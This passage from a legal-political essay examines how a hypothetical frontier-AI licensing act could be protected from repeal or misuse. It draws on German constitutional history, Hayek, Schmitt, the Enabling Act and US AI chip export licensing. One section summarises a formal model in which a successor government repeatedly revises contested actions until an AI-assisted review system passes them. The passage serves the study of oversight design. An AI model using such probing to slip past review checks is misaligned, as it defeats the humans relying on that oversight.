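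German courts have dealt with that problem in nuclear licensing. Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed officials to license a plant only if the operator had taken the precautions required by the state of science and technology, but it didn't list those precautions. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld this open standard in its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, reasoning that an adaptable standard protected people better because a fixed list would soon be outdated. That reasoning suits frontier AI, where a list would become outdated even faster. However, officials who can adapt a standard can also relax it.

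The second and third clauses are better candidates than the first. They require a public register and a yearly outside audit without setting any technical figures, and a court can easily tell whether a company is registered or has been audited in the past year. Rules on what the audit must examine would have to stay in a statute or regulation, because they will change with the technology. A legislative majority could therefore leave the audit requirement in the constitution but reduce the audit itself to a short questionnaire.

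A constitution can also create the agency described in the fourth clause. California's constitution establishes the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates privately owned electricity and telephone companies, so the legislature cannot abolish it by passing a law. But guaranteeing the agency's existence would not stop a majority from weakening it.

A constitutional version of the Example Act might therefore read: "No one may train an AI model that could cause a catastrophe without a license from an independent authority. The authority shall decide which models this covers, and shall review that decision every year. License holders shall appear on a public register and undergo a yearly outside audit." This would prevent a simple majority from repealing the license requirement or changing its scope by statute, as Congress did with beer. A court could order the authority to carry out a review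 it had skipped, but would find it much harder to rule that a review had set the wrong threshold.

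## The rule-of-law critique of power bound only by procedure

Rules that require a two-thirds vote or a referendum control how lawmakers decide but, apart from rare exceptions such as the unamendable part of Germany's Basic Law, don't limit what they decide. A large enough majority can follow these rules and still abolish a license requirement, an opposition party or the rules themselves. Some legal theorists have concluded that power bound only by procedure is not bound at all, and that the rule of law must also restrict the content of legislation.

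The argument has four steps:

1. A legislature bound only by procedure may pass any law, as long as it follows the procedure.
2. The procedure is itself a matter of law, so the legislature may change or abolish it.
3. A limit that a legislature may abolish does not bind it.
4. Therefore procedure alone does not bind a legislature.

The first step seems true by definition, but whether it holds depends on what counts as procedure. A rule that elected members must vote on every bill can be followed only if there has been an election, and an election requires that the government's opponents be free to criticize it and run for office. If those freedoms are part of the procedure, a law abolishing them violates the procedure, so the legislature is not free to pass any law it likes.

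Countries differ on whether a legislature may change its own procedure. The British Parliament can probably do so freely, but the New South Wales Parliament could not remove its referendum rule without holding a referendum. But Parliament and the voters together could have removed it, so the second step still holds if "the legislature" means everyone whose agreement the law requires.

The third step is the weakest. A tenant who can end a lease on three months' notice is still bound for three months, and South Africa's two-thirds rule on voting rights held for five years against a government determined to get around it. The argument shows only that procedure cannot bind a majority large and patient enough to satisfy it, and for the Example Act a simple majority is large enough.

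### Hayek's limits on what a law may contain

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek treated the rule of law as a standard that a law can fail even if a legislature passed it correctly. He held that laws that coerce people should be general, known in advance and equal for everyone, so that people can plan their lives around them. Chuang's *On Hayek’s Liberal Conception of the Rule of Law* describes this as a formal conception, because it leaves no room for laws that redistribute wealth in the name of social justice.

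Hayek distrusted licensing because it can replace a general rule with a series of personal decisions. He accepted that a state could reserve an occupation for people with certain qualifications, as long as every qualified person had an enforceable right to a license. He objected to letting an official turn away a qualified applicant, for example because the official thought the area already had enough suppliers.

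The Example Act would only partly satisfy Hayek. The first clause is a general rule that specifies a number. The fourth directs an agency to grant licenses but does not specify when it must, so the agency could refuse a developer that had met every published requirement. Hayek would probably want the legislature to list the necessary precautions and entitle every developer that took them to a license. That is hard to reconcile with the German court's reasoning in *Kalkar* that an open standard protects people better when technology is changing quickly.

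Hayek's *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in three volumes between 1973 and 1979, deals with the legislature itself. In *Legal Safeguards Against Omnipotent Lawmakers*, a review of the last volume, Lemieux describes Hayek's ideal as a government limited by law in order to protect a self-regulating society. Hayek thought unlimited power made a legislature weak, because interest groups would know it could grant them any favor, and it would need their votes too much to refuse.

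Hayek proposed splitting the legislature into two assemblies. One would make only general rules. Its members would serve for 15 years, and each year the people turning 45 would elect a fifteenth of them. The other assembly, elected in the usual way, would govern within those rules, and a constitutional court would settle disputes between the two.

Under this system, a new political movement would need eight years of elections to replace a majority of the rule-making assembly. That would do much to protect a licensing law from a sudden swing in public opinion, but the protection comes from a procedural rule about terms of office. Hayek's limits on content would not prevent repeal, because an act that frees every developer from licensing is just as general as one that requires a license. Those limits restrict what a government may force people to do, but do not oblige it to keep regulating.

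They may not restrict even that very much. Hamowy (1978), in *Law and the Liberal Society*, argued that Hayek's rule of law guarantees personal freedom no better than a government with broad discretion does. For example, a law that forbade everyone from leaving the country would be general, certain and equal.

### Schmitt on closing the door

Carl Schmitt's *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932) offers a different critique of procedure. Schmitt, a German constitutional lawyer, asked why a defeated party should obey laws it voted against, and answered that it has an equal chance of winning next time. But if law is simply whatever a majority enacts, the majority can take that chance away, for instance by outlawing its opponents. The losers then cannot gain power the way the majority did, and they have no legal ground for complaint.

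Schmitt added that whoever holds office has an advantage even without passing such a law. Officeholders decide what vague terms such as "public order" and "emergency" mean. Courts and citizens presume that officeholders' orders are lawful, and people must usually obey them at once, even if a court later overturns them. An AI agency that raised its compute threshold to exempt most developers would have a mild form of this advantage, because those developers could train without licenses while the agency's critics were still preparing their case.

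The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* calls the book a "clear-sighted analysis" of how parliamentary government broke down in Germany. Schmitt served the dictatorship that followed. He joined the Nazi Party in May 1933, defended Hitler's murder of political rivals in 1934, and organized a 1936 conference against Jewish influence on German law. In *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?*, Atanassow, Kaiser and colleagues describe him as "a leading legal voice" of the regime.

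Schmitt's record is a good reason to be suspicious of his remedy, though it does not refute the argument. He thought the constitution had a core that no majority could amend, and in the crisis of 1932 he looked to the president to defend the state. But whoever decides which party threatens the core can also use that power to shut rivals out of government. When the national government removed Prussia's elected government in July 1932, Schmitt defended the removal in court, and lawyers on the Prussian side turned his own theory of the equal chance against him. In January 1933 the president, Paul von Hindenburg, appointed Hitler chancellor.

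### The Enabling Act of March 1933

The Enabling Act is the standard example of a democracy that abolished itself by lawful means. It allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. Article 76 of the Weimar Constitution permitted constitutional changes if two-thirds of the members of the elected chamber, the Reichstag, were present and two-thirds of those present voted in favor.

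On March 5, 1933, the Nazis and their conservative allies won 340 of the Reichstag's 647 seats. A fire had destroyed its building a week earlier, and Hindenburg had responded with an emergency decree that suspended basic rights. The police used the decree to arrest Communist deputies and other opponents.

In *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, Schneider (1953) reconstructed the government's planning from cabinet minutes. On March 15 the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, calculated that 432 deputies had to attend if the 81 Communists still counted as members, and 378 if they did not. Hermann Göring, who presided over the Reichstag, suggested throwing out some Social Democrats, which would have made it harder to reach the required attendance.

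The attendance rule gave the opposition a real chance to block the Act. The Communists were in prison or in hiding. If all 120 Social Democrats and all 19 members of the Bavarian People's Party had also stayed away, only 427 deputies would have remained, five too few. Frick therefore had the Reichstag change its standing orders so that members who were absent without an excuse counted as present, with Göring deciding which excuses were acceptable. Only the Social Democrats spoke against the change. Schneider considers it a plain breach of Article 76 and thinks the Reichstag abandoned the constitution at that point, before it had debated the Act.

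The government also courted the Centre Party, a Catholic party with 73 deputies. Hitler assured its leaders that he would use his new powers sparingly. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor from the party, later recalled that Hitler and Frick had also promised a letter restoring civil liberties and claimed it had already been delivered, but it never arrived.

When the Reichstag met on March 23, Nazi paramilitaries stood in the chamber. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, the Nazis had kept all 81 Communists and 26 of the Social Democrats from taking their seats. Hitler offered the other parties cooperation but said he was equally ready to treat a refusal as a declaration of resistance. The Act needed 359 of the 538 votes cast and passed by 444 to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it.

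The Bundestag's *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933* (2006) points out that the Act would have had its two-thirds majority even if the Communists had voted, since its 444 votes exceeded the 432 required in a full house of 647. But the arrests might have decided the result if the Centre Party had refused to support the Act. Without the 72 Centre deputies who voted for it, the government would have had 372 votes, which was still more than two-thirds of those present but 60 too few in a full house.

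The Reichsrat, which represented the state governments, raised no objection that evening. The Nazis already controlled every state government, in several states through commissioners the national government had installed. A court had ruled in October 1932 that Prussia's elected government kept its votes in the Reichsrat, but Hindenburg took those votes away by decree in February 1933.

The Act contained several limits of its own, which had reassured the other parties. None of them lasted.

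| Limit in the Enabling Act | What happened |
|---|---|
| Government laws could not affect the Reichstag as an institution | The government banned every party except the Nazi Party in July 1933 |
| Government laws could not affect the Reichsrat as an institution | A law abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934 |
| The president kept his rights | The government merged the presidency with Hitler's office in August 1934 |
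| The Act would lapse if another government replaced the existing one | The main conservative minister left in June 1933, and the Act stayed in force |
| The Act would expire on April 1, 1937 | The Reichstag extended it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943 |

### Did procedure fail, or did the Nazis break it?

Schneider tried to judge the Act by the law as most German jurists then understood it. The leading commentators, Gerhard Anschütz and Richard Thoma, held that Article 76 allowed any amendment, even one that ended democracy. Schmitt had argued otherwise in 1928 but had persuaded few jurists. Hitler took the majority view when he testified in a treason trial in 1930 that the constitution prescribed his movement's methods but not its goal. On the majority view, nothing in the Act's content made it unlawful.

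Schneider had no doubt that excluding the Communists from the Reichstag vote on the Enabling Act was illegal, and German History in Documents and Images also calls it illegal. But Schneider thought jurists in 1933 would not have considered the vote void for that reason, because enough deputies were present. The Bundestag's account treats the constitutionality of the Act's passage as still disputed.

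The stronger argument seems to be that the Nazis broke the procedure. A two-thirds rule works only if members can attend and are free to vote no, and the government had imprisoned some of them and threatened the rest. But the procedure also failed, because the emergency decree used to make the arrests relied on a power that the constitution gave the president.

The Enabling Act is therefore weaker evidence against relying on procedure than its reputation suggests. It is also evidence against limits on content, the solution Hayek and Schmitt preferred, because the limits in the table were of that kind and stopped working once the government controlled everyone who might have enforced them. German judges could have challenged the Act, but they accepted Hitler's government as legitimate.

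### Should a democracy defend itself against a majority?

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who taught in Cologne, argued in a 1932 essay, "Verteidigung der Demokratie" (Defense of Democracy), that a democracy that imposed itself on the majority by force was no longer a democracy. Baume and Ragazzoni (2026), in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, quote his advice to remain faithful to one's flag "even when the ship is sinking", in the hope that the idea of liberty would one day return.

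Baume and Ragazzoni trace this position to Kelsen's belief that nobody can prove political values to be true. If so, every opinion deserves a hearing, and the fairest way to settle a disagreement is to let the majority decide. But the majority may be wrong, so the minority must have "a full opportunity of becoming the majority."

This condition brings Kelsen closer to the critics of pure procedure than he first appears. He held that a majority that outlaws its opponents has ended democracy, but he denied that democrats could prevent this by force without ending democracy themselves. Baume and Ragazzoni object that some minorities, such as linguistic or religious ones, have no realistic prospect of becoming a majority. They also think Kelsen was too confident that majorities would compromise.

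Karl Loewenstein (1937), who had left Germany for the United States, drew the opposite lesson in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*. He blamed the Weimar Republic's collapse partly on an exaggerated respect for legal form. He saw fascism as a technique for gaining power by exploiting free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament, and called democracy's own machinery "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city."

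He proposed that democracies become "militant" and restrict the technique by law, for example by banning party militias and political uniforms. The Weimar Republic had outlawed political uniforms for less than two months in 1932, and some state governments had not enforced the ban. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, published later that year, Loewenstein cited Finland as a country that had defended itself more firmly.

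Loewenstein was willing to violate fundamental rights to save them, and his recommended tools included "enabling legislation", the device Hitler had used four years earlier. The effect of such powers therefore depends heavily on who holds them. Baume and Ragazzoni note that West Germany later used its defenses to keep people with far-left sympathies out of public service, including some who did not clearly threaten democracy. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, likewise concludes that Loewenstein's model can harm the democracy it is meant to protect.

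Neither side of this debate gives supporters of AI licensing a reason to restrict their opponents. A party that campaigns to abolish licenses is using its freedom for an ordinary purpose, and even Loewenstein aimed his measures at movements that wanted to end elections.

### Does procedure have moral content?

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that procedure has moral content. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he held that lawmakers must meet eight requirements to make law at all. The rules must be general, public, clear, consistent and possible to obey. They must not apply retroactively or change too often, and officials must follow them.

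H. L. A. Hart replied that these were principles of effective government, which a wicked ruler could also follow. Fuller thought that wicked rulers would find them a burden in practice, and the Nazis did often resort to secret and retroactive laws. On July 3, 1934, for example, the cabinet used its power under the Enabling Act to declare the political murders of the previous days lawful.

Repealing the Example Act would meet all eight requirements if the legislature did it openly and without retroactive effect. Keeping the Act but not enforcing it might fail the last requirement, that officials follow the published rules. For example, the Act might say that the agency shall withdraw licenses from developers who breach their duties, while the agency has decided never to withdraw one. Fuller's account gives a principled reason to prefer open repeal to quiet neglect, even though both leave developers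 without supervision.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, places more weight on hearings. In "The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure" (2011), he argued that letting people present evidence and answer the case against them respects their dignity as people who can explain themselves. He had earlier argued that legislatures should likewise make law openly, carefully and after listening to opponents. Schneider estimates that the Enabling Act's second reading took about three minutes and its third about one, so by Waldron's standards its passage hardly counted as a legislative procedure, whatever the vote.

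Fuller and Waldron weaken the critique's first step, because a legislature that takes procedure seriously cannot pass just any law in any manner. But on their accounts, a majority could repeal a license requirement after proper hearings.

### Dismantling a constitution by lawful means

More recent would-be autocrats have usually avoided anything as blatant as the arrests of 1933. David Landau's "Abusive Constitutionalism" (2013) describes how leaders amend or replace constitutions to make their countries significantly less democratic. Such leaders still hold elections but make them much harder to lose, for instance by extending their own terms and filling the courts with allies.

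Courts have occasionally stopped leaders from using legal procedures to remove limits on their power. Colombia amended its constitution in 2004 to let President Álvaro Uribe run for a second consecutive term, and its Constitutional Court accepted the change. In 2010 the court blocked a referendum on a third term, partly because twelve years in office would have given one president too much influence over the bodies meant to check him. Uribe complied. In Bolivia, by contrast, voters refused in 2016 to let President Evo Morales run again, but the next year the constitutional tribunal set aside the term limit as a violation of his rights. Limits on the content of laws, like procedural rules, therefore depend on the people who apply them.

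In "Autocratic Legalism" (2018), Kim Lane Scheppele studied elected leaders, including Hungary's Viktor Orbán, who use their mandates and the law to remove checks on their power. She had earlier coined "Frankenstate" for a system of rules that each exist in some respectable democracy but are dangerous together. A reviewer who compares the rules one at a time with those of other countries may find nothing wrong.

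Her work suggests looking at what else a majority passes alongside a repeal. An act abolishing AI licenses might mean something different if the same majority also takes over the election commission than if the rest of the session deals with roads and schools.

### Reversible and self-sealing repeal

Schmitt's image of the door and Kelsen's condition about minorities suggest a more modest test for AI laws. A repeal is *reversible* if its opponents can still win a majority and restore the law by roughly the same means the repealers used. It is *self-sealing* if the repealers also remove or obstruct those means.

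Most repeals are reversible. Colorado's legislature could bring back its 2024 AI Act next year with simple majorities and the governor's signature. A future president could reissue Executive Order 14110 on the first day in office. Supporters of these measures may think repealing them was a serious mistake, but they lost in the way people in a democracy regularly lose. Calling every such defeat an attack on the rule of law would make real attacks harder to recognize.

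A majority would seal its repeal against reversal if it abolished the Example Act and then required a two-thirds vote for any new license law. It would seal the repeal more thoroughly if it banned parties that supported licensing or postponed the next election. By the same test, the Example Act's fifth clause would also be self-sealing, because it lets 51 members require 67 votes for repeal.

A later majority can reverse a repeal, but perhaps not all of its consequences. If a developer that no longer needs a license publishes the weights of a dangerous model, restoring the license requirement will not recall the copies. That is a strong reason to vote against the repeal, or to delay it until someone has studied the risk. But legislatures also make irreversible decisions when they approve a dam or go to war, and nobody thinks those decisions are illegitimate just because they are irreversible.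 The objection becomes a constitutional one if the consequence destroys people's ability to govern themselves, for example if the developer or the government could use the model to rig elections.

The Congressional Review Act is harder to classify. Suppose that 51 senators, the House and a new president use it to cancel an agency's detailed rules for AI audits. The agency could then issue similar rules only under a new law, and it normally takes 60 senators to let a law pass. Restoring the rules would therefore take nine more senators than cancelling them did.

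The two best-known precedents had different outcomes. In 2001 Congress cancelled a rule on workplace injuries caused by repetitive strain, and no comparable national rule replaced it in the following two decades. In 2017 Congress cancelled a rule that required oil and mining companies to disclose payments to governments. An older statute still required a rule on that subject, so the Securities and Exchange Commission issued a different version in 2020.

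The bar on similar rules would therefore make it harder to reverse a decision to cancel the audit rules. But the bar does not affect elections, and a future Senate majority could abolish the 60-vote requirement.

A different difficulty is that secrecy can make a repeal hard to reverse. A majority could repeal the Example Act, close the agency, order its files destroyed, and make it a crime for AI company employees to tell outsiders that a model has dangerous capabilities. Everyone could still vote, and a simple majority could restore the Act at any time. But people who wanted to restore it would have trouble learning whether it was needed, and more trouble persuading anyone else.

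The parts of that package need to be judged separately. Ending the register and the audits reduces what the public knows, but so does repealing any disclosure law, and a later majority can start collecting the information again. Destroying the files is worse, because it permanently erases several years of evidence and the majority gains little from it. The ban on disclosure comes closest to what Kelsen feared, since a minority that is forbidden to describe the danger has lost much of its chance to become a majority.

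Some secrecy would still be reasonable. A law could forbid employees to publish model weights or instructions for making a pathogen, but still let them warn a regulator, legislator or journalist that a model is dangerous. A US court could strike down a broader ban under the First Amendment's protection of speech without having to decide whether AI developers should need a license.

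## When a licensing regime is kept and turned to another purpose

Conversion means keeping a legal regime in force but using it for a different purpose. Political scientists, notably James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, use the term for one of the ways institutions change without being abolished. Conversion leaves the Example Act's clauses in place and, unlike hollowing out, can leave the agency stronger. A government that converted the Act might hire more examiners and refuse more licenses. Anyone who judged the regime by its budget or number of inspections would think it was thriving.

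A government can usually turn a licensing regime to another purpose without passing a new law. It needs only to control the officials who run the agency, which often depends on whether it can dismiss them.

### How a successor could use the Example Act unchanged

Because the fourth clause sets no criteria or deadline for granting licenses, the agency under a new government could approve a political ally's application within a week and keep asking a rival for more data. It would never have to refuse the rival, because the first clause forbids training without a license. This default makes a license requirement stronger than a recall power, but also more useful to a regulator that wants to punish a particular company.

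The third clause requires an outside audit but does not specify who chooses the examiner or what the audit covers. The agency could accept a short questionnaire from companies it favored and demand every internal email from a company that had criticized the government. The fourth clause does not distinguish serious breaches from trivial ones, so the agency could withdraw the company's license if the examiner found one late form. The company would then have to stop training while it appealed, which gives the agency the advantage Schmitt thought officeholders always have.

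A challenge to a critic's license can hurt the critic even if it fails. In September 1972 President Nixon, angry about the Washington Post's coverage of Watergate, said privately that the company would have trouble renewing its television licenses. Challengers, some of them Nixon supporters, soon opposed the renewals for its two Florida stations. The company kept both licenses, but spent more than two years and over $1 million in legal fees defending them.

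A government could also interpret a standard so loosely that it has no effect, for example by accepting a developer's own law firm as an "outside examiner". An agency that did this for every developer would leave the Act in force but ineffective, while one that did it only for its allies would turn the Act into a privilege for them.

A government can turn a licensing regime to another purpose without being corrupt. It might withhold licenses from developers that refused to lower their prices or build data centers in the country, and many voters would approve. But a dangerous model could then get a license because its developer had agreed to lower prices.

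### Peterson's model of inherited procedures

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, offers a formal account of how a new government might exploit procedures it inherits. The paper concerns AI that officials use inside public administration, not the licensing of companies that build AI. It is a mathematical model, and Peterson does not test it on any data. It has three stages:

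1. Statutes, organizational design and long-term investment determine the safeguards against abuse.
2. Under pressure to cut costs and delays, institutions decide how much official business to route through AI-assisted review (the scale) and how far to standardize that review (the codification).
3. A new executive inherits the system. With some probability it is autocratic and tries to weaken the limits on its own power.

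Peterson divides the actions an executive might take into clearly allowed, clearly forbidden and contested. The review procedure either passes each action or flags it, and a flag delays or blocks the action. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface". A pass is an administrative judgment, so a contested action can pass even if a court might later find it unlawful.

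An autocrat can break the rules openly or work within them. Working within them means drafting a contested action, seeing whether it passes, revising it until it does, and reusing what worked. In the model, the probability that this succeeds is:

p = 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs

Here x is the scale and s is the codification, from 0 to 1. μ₀ is the vulnerability that would exist without a standardized system, and η is larger when safeguards are weaker. μ is the expected number of harmful actions that pass and last long enough to matter, and p is the probability of at least one such action. Scale and codification multiply each other because a larger system gives officials more places to attempt such actions, while a more standardized one lets them reuse a successful tactic elsewhere.

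The threshold for exploitation is the value of x at which p reaches a level too dangerous to accept. Suppose that level is 40 percent, with invented values of 0.1 for μ₀ and 1 for η. If review is fully standardized, the system reaches the threshold when it handles 41 percent of official decisions. If codification is only 0.48, it reaches the threshold at 86 percent.

Codification also helps, because records and uniform criteria make open abuse easier to detect. Peterson assumes that each further step of codification deters less open abuse than the last. The table below applies an example from the paper's appendix to a system that handles half of official decisions. In this example, which again uses invented numbers, open abuse succeeds 60 percent of the time without codification, and that rate falls exponentially as codification increases.

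| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.48 | 14% | 29% | 39% |
| 1 | 3% | 45% | 47% |

In this example, total risk is lowest at a codification of about 0.48 and rises with further codification. Peterson acknowledges that this increase can disappear if codification also settles contested cases quickly enough. An appendix splits codification into auditability, meaning records that let overseers check decisions, and standardization, which makes the boundary predictable to insiders. In the model, auditability only lowers the risk and standardization only raises it. Risk falls and then rises when a reform increases both together, as Peterson thinks reforms commonly do.

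According to the persistence result, if a crisis pushes a government to expand the system past the threshold, a later democratic government may repair it only partly. The first repairs are worth making, but further ones become too burdensome before the system is safe again. Peterson proves this only for cases that fit this pattern, so the result shows that lasting vulnerability is possible, not that it is common.

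Some of this applies to licensing AI developers. Nobody can define exactly when a frontier model is safe enough, so a licensing agency also has to make yes-or-no decisions in contested cases. Its officials learn which decisions a court or a legislative committee will challenge. A new government inherits their files and habits, and is likely to adjust the established agency rather than rebuild it.

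Peterson's argument about scale applies poorly to frontier licensing. The autocrat in that argument succeeds by trying many variants across many routine decisions, whereas a frontier licensing agency might decide a few dozen applications a year. Its human staff may also refuse orders or leak them. Peterson thinks AI review reduces this kind of friction, so the mechanism would matter more if the agency used AI to assess applications. But with so few applicants, a hostile government hardly needs a subtle search, since a single refusal could keep a rival from training its next model for a year.

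### The license requirement for AI chips

American export licensing shows how far a government can change a licensing regime without dropping the license requirement. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods need an export license and how to judge applications. Until January 2026, it applied a presumption of denial to applications to export advanced AI chips to China.

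The administration announced on social media in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security then issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the rule as essentially codifying the announcement. Exporters still need a license for the H200 and similar or weaker chips, but the bureau now reviews applications case by case when exporters meet certain conditions. For example, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American users, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

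The bureau issued the rule without advance notice or public comment, as the 2018 Act allows. The executive made the whole change without a vote in Congress.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. The figures come from records whose release the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on November 19 in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports that only Tencent was on it when the bureau approved the sales.

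Far fewer chips reached China, at least at first. Nvidia had delivered none by May, and in July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Business Today reports that Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, then stopped shipping.

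Whether this was conversion depends on what the regime was for. Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) statement that controls should change with technology and that selling the H200 under conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." The 2018 Act requires officials to consider the effect of controls on the American economy, so the new policy could be a different judgment about the same purpose. But according to Mondaq, a presidential proclamation issued the day after the bureau released its rule put a 25 percent tariff on covered chips imported for customers outside the United States. Since the rule requires testing in the United States, chips made in Taiwan must enter the country on their way to China. The government therefore began to earn money from sales that the regime had existed to prevent, which looks like a new purpose.

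An administration of either party can also keep a license requirement while approving most applications. In early 2022, the Biden administration approved 192 of the 242 applications it decided for exports to blacklisted Chinese companies (Reuters, 2023). Those licenses covered many kinds of goods, so the approval rate is not comparable with the one for AI chips.

Congress has been slower than the executive, which both loosened and tightened the chip controls within a year. On January 21 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would write a license requirement for certain chips into statute, over White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026). Lau and colleagues report that in late November lawmakers were still trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. By then the Commerce Department had tightened the controls with an interim rule on November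 16 aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centers.

### Safeguards against misuse

The Example Act could limit the agency's discretion with narrow criteria. For example, it could list ten safety tests and require the agency, within 90 days of the results, to license any developer whose model passed them. The agency could then no longer stall a rival or license an ally that had failed.

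But with precise criteria, a hostile successor also knows exactly what will pass. Officials could coach an ally to pass the ten tests with a model that was dangerous in a way the tests didn't cover, and the records would show no problem. A vaguer standard such as "acceptable risk" would make this harder to hide, because the agency's experts could object on the record. But it would also let the agency refuse a rival's safe model. Companies already exploit precise limits without officials' help. After the United States restricted AI chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia designed a chip for China that fell just below one of the limits, and the government had to rewrite the rule a year later.

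Peterson's distinction between auditability and standardization suggests a partial solution. The Act could specify procedures precisely, including deadlines, equal treatment and who chooses the examiner, while keeping the tests themselves hard to predict. Evaluators working separately from the licensing officials could draw the tests from a large confidential pool and publish the results afterward. But an honest developer could not be sure in advance of getting a license, and Hayek wanted law to remove that kind of uncertainty.

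A duty to publish reasons would help outsiders tell a safety decision from a political one. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export-control powers to order the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to two released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the concern was a way to bypass Fable 5's safety controls, which it considered a minor problem.

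Three months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. That history is a reason to suspect retaliation but does not prove it. If the problem was as serious as the government apparently believed, officials had used export controls as an emergency safety power, which many supporters of AI licensing would welcome. Without published reasons, the public cannot tell which account is right. Published reasons can be false, but a court or a journalist can compare them with the evidence and with earlier decisions.

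Courts have stopped officials from using a safety licensing law for another purpose before. In the 1880s, San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from the city's board of supervisors, supposedly because of the fire risk. The board refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of about 80 others. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the US Supreme Court held that the city had applied a neutral law in a discriminatory way. The numbers made the discrimination easy to see, but if an AI agency favored one developer over another, a court might have only two decisions to compare, each with a plausible technical excuse.

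Congress can also limit judicial review of a licensing regime. The 2018 Act excludes export licensing from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company can bring little except constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their legal powers. The Example Act should expressly provide for judicial review and for fast decisions, because a developer that wins after two years may have lost its market.

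Outside access to the agency's findings is useful even without a lawsuit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains that export license data are confidential by law, but that the chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can request them. A committee can publish the data if it finds that secrecy is "contrary to the national interest", a test quoted in Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026). In this case the public saw the approvals about six months after the last one, and only because a committee chair from the president's own party chose to release them.

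The Example Act would be safer if it required every audit report to be sent automatically to legislators from both the majority and the minority, and a redacted version to be published. The public version would be redacted because a full report could reveal security weaknesses to thieves. Releasing every report this way would also protect a developer from a government that wanted to embarrass it with selected findings.

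### Does protection from repeal make conversion worse?

If the courts enforced a two-thirds rule for repeal, a hostile majority of 55 could not repeal the Example Act and would have more reason to turn it to another purpose. If the agency then began to hand out licenses as political favors, a later majority of 60 could not abolish the Act either, even though it no longer served the purpose for which its supporters had protected it.

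A converted licensing regime could also be more dangerous than having none. A reckless developer with political connections might still get a license, just as it could train what it likes if no license were required. But the government would also decide who may build the most capable AI systems, and it could favor a company that promised to help it stay in power through surveillance or propaganda.

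However, if a government converted the licensing regime without new legislation, its successor could use the same control over the agency to restore honest licensing without repealing the statute. Protection from repeal does the most harm if the officials who converted the regime serve long terms, like those Fidesz appointed in Hungary, or if the conversion helps the government avoid losing an election.

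The danger also depends on which clauses the legislature protects from repeal. Refusing a license can stop a critic from training a model, while an audit or a register can only burden the critic. A legislature that feared the regime would be turned to another purpose could entrench the audits, the register and the duty to publish reasons, but leave the power to refuse licenses in an ordinary statute. A later majority could then repeal that power if the agency abused it, but it could also do so at developers' request.

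## The democratic case against entrenchment, and the reply from precommitment

A two-thirds rule for repealing the Example Act could be undemocratic even if a court upheld it. A majority that protects any clause from repeal is deciding for people who may later disagree. The oldest argument against doing so, often called the dead-hand objection, is that past generations have no right to govern the living.

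### The dead-hand objection

Thomas Jefferson worked the objection out with mortality tables in September 1789, while he was the American minister in Paris. His *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* starts from the claim that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living. A usufruct is a right to use property and take what it produces without using the property up. The argument then runs as follows:

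1. The dead have no rights over the earth, so nobody can burden land with debts that outlast their own life.
2. A society has no more rights than its members have together, so a whole generation cannot do this either.
3. A generation's decision lasts until most of the adults alive at the time have died. Using figures from the French naturalist Buffon, Jefferson calculated that this takes 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.
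4. Every law and constitution therefore expires after 19 years. Enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right."

Jefferson argued that laws should expire even if the living can repeal them. He wrote that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent", because representation is unequal, factions and bribery corrupt assemblies, and every proposal has to get past several checks. The US Senate's 60-vote rule is a modern example of such a check. By Jefferson's standard, even a federal version of the Example Act with no special protection from repeal would bind later majorities too tightly.

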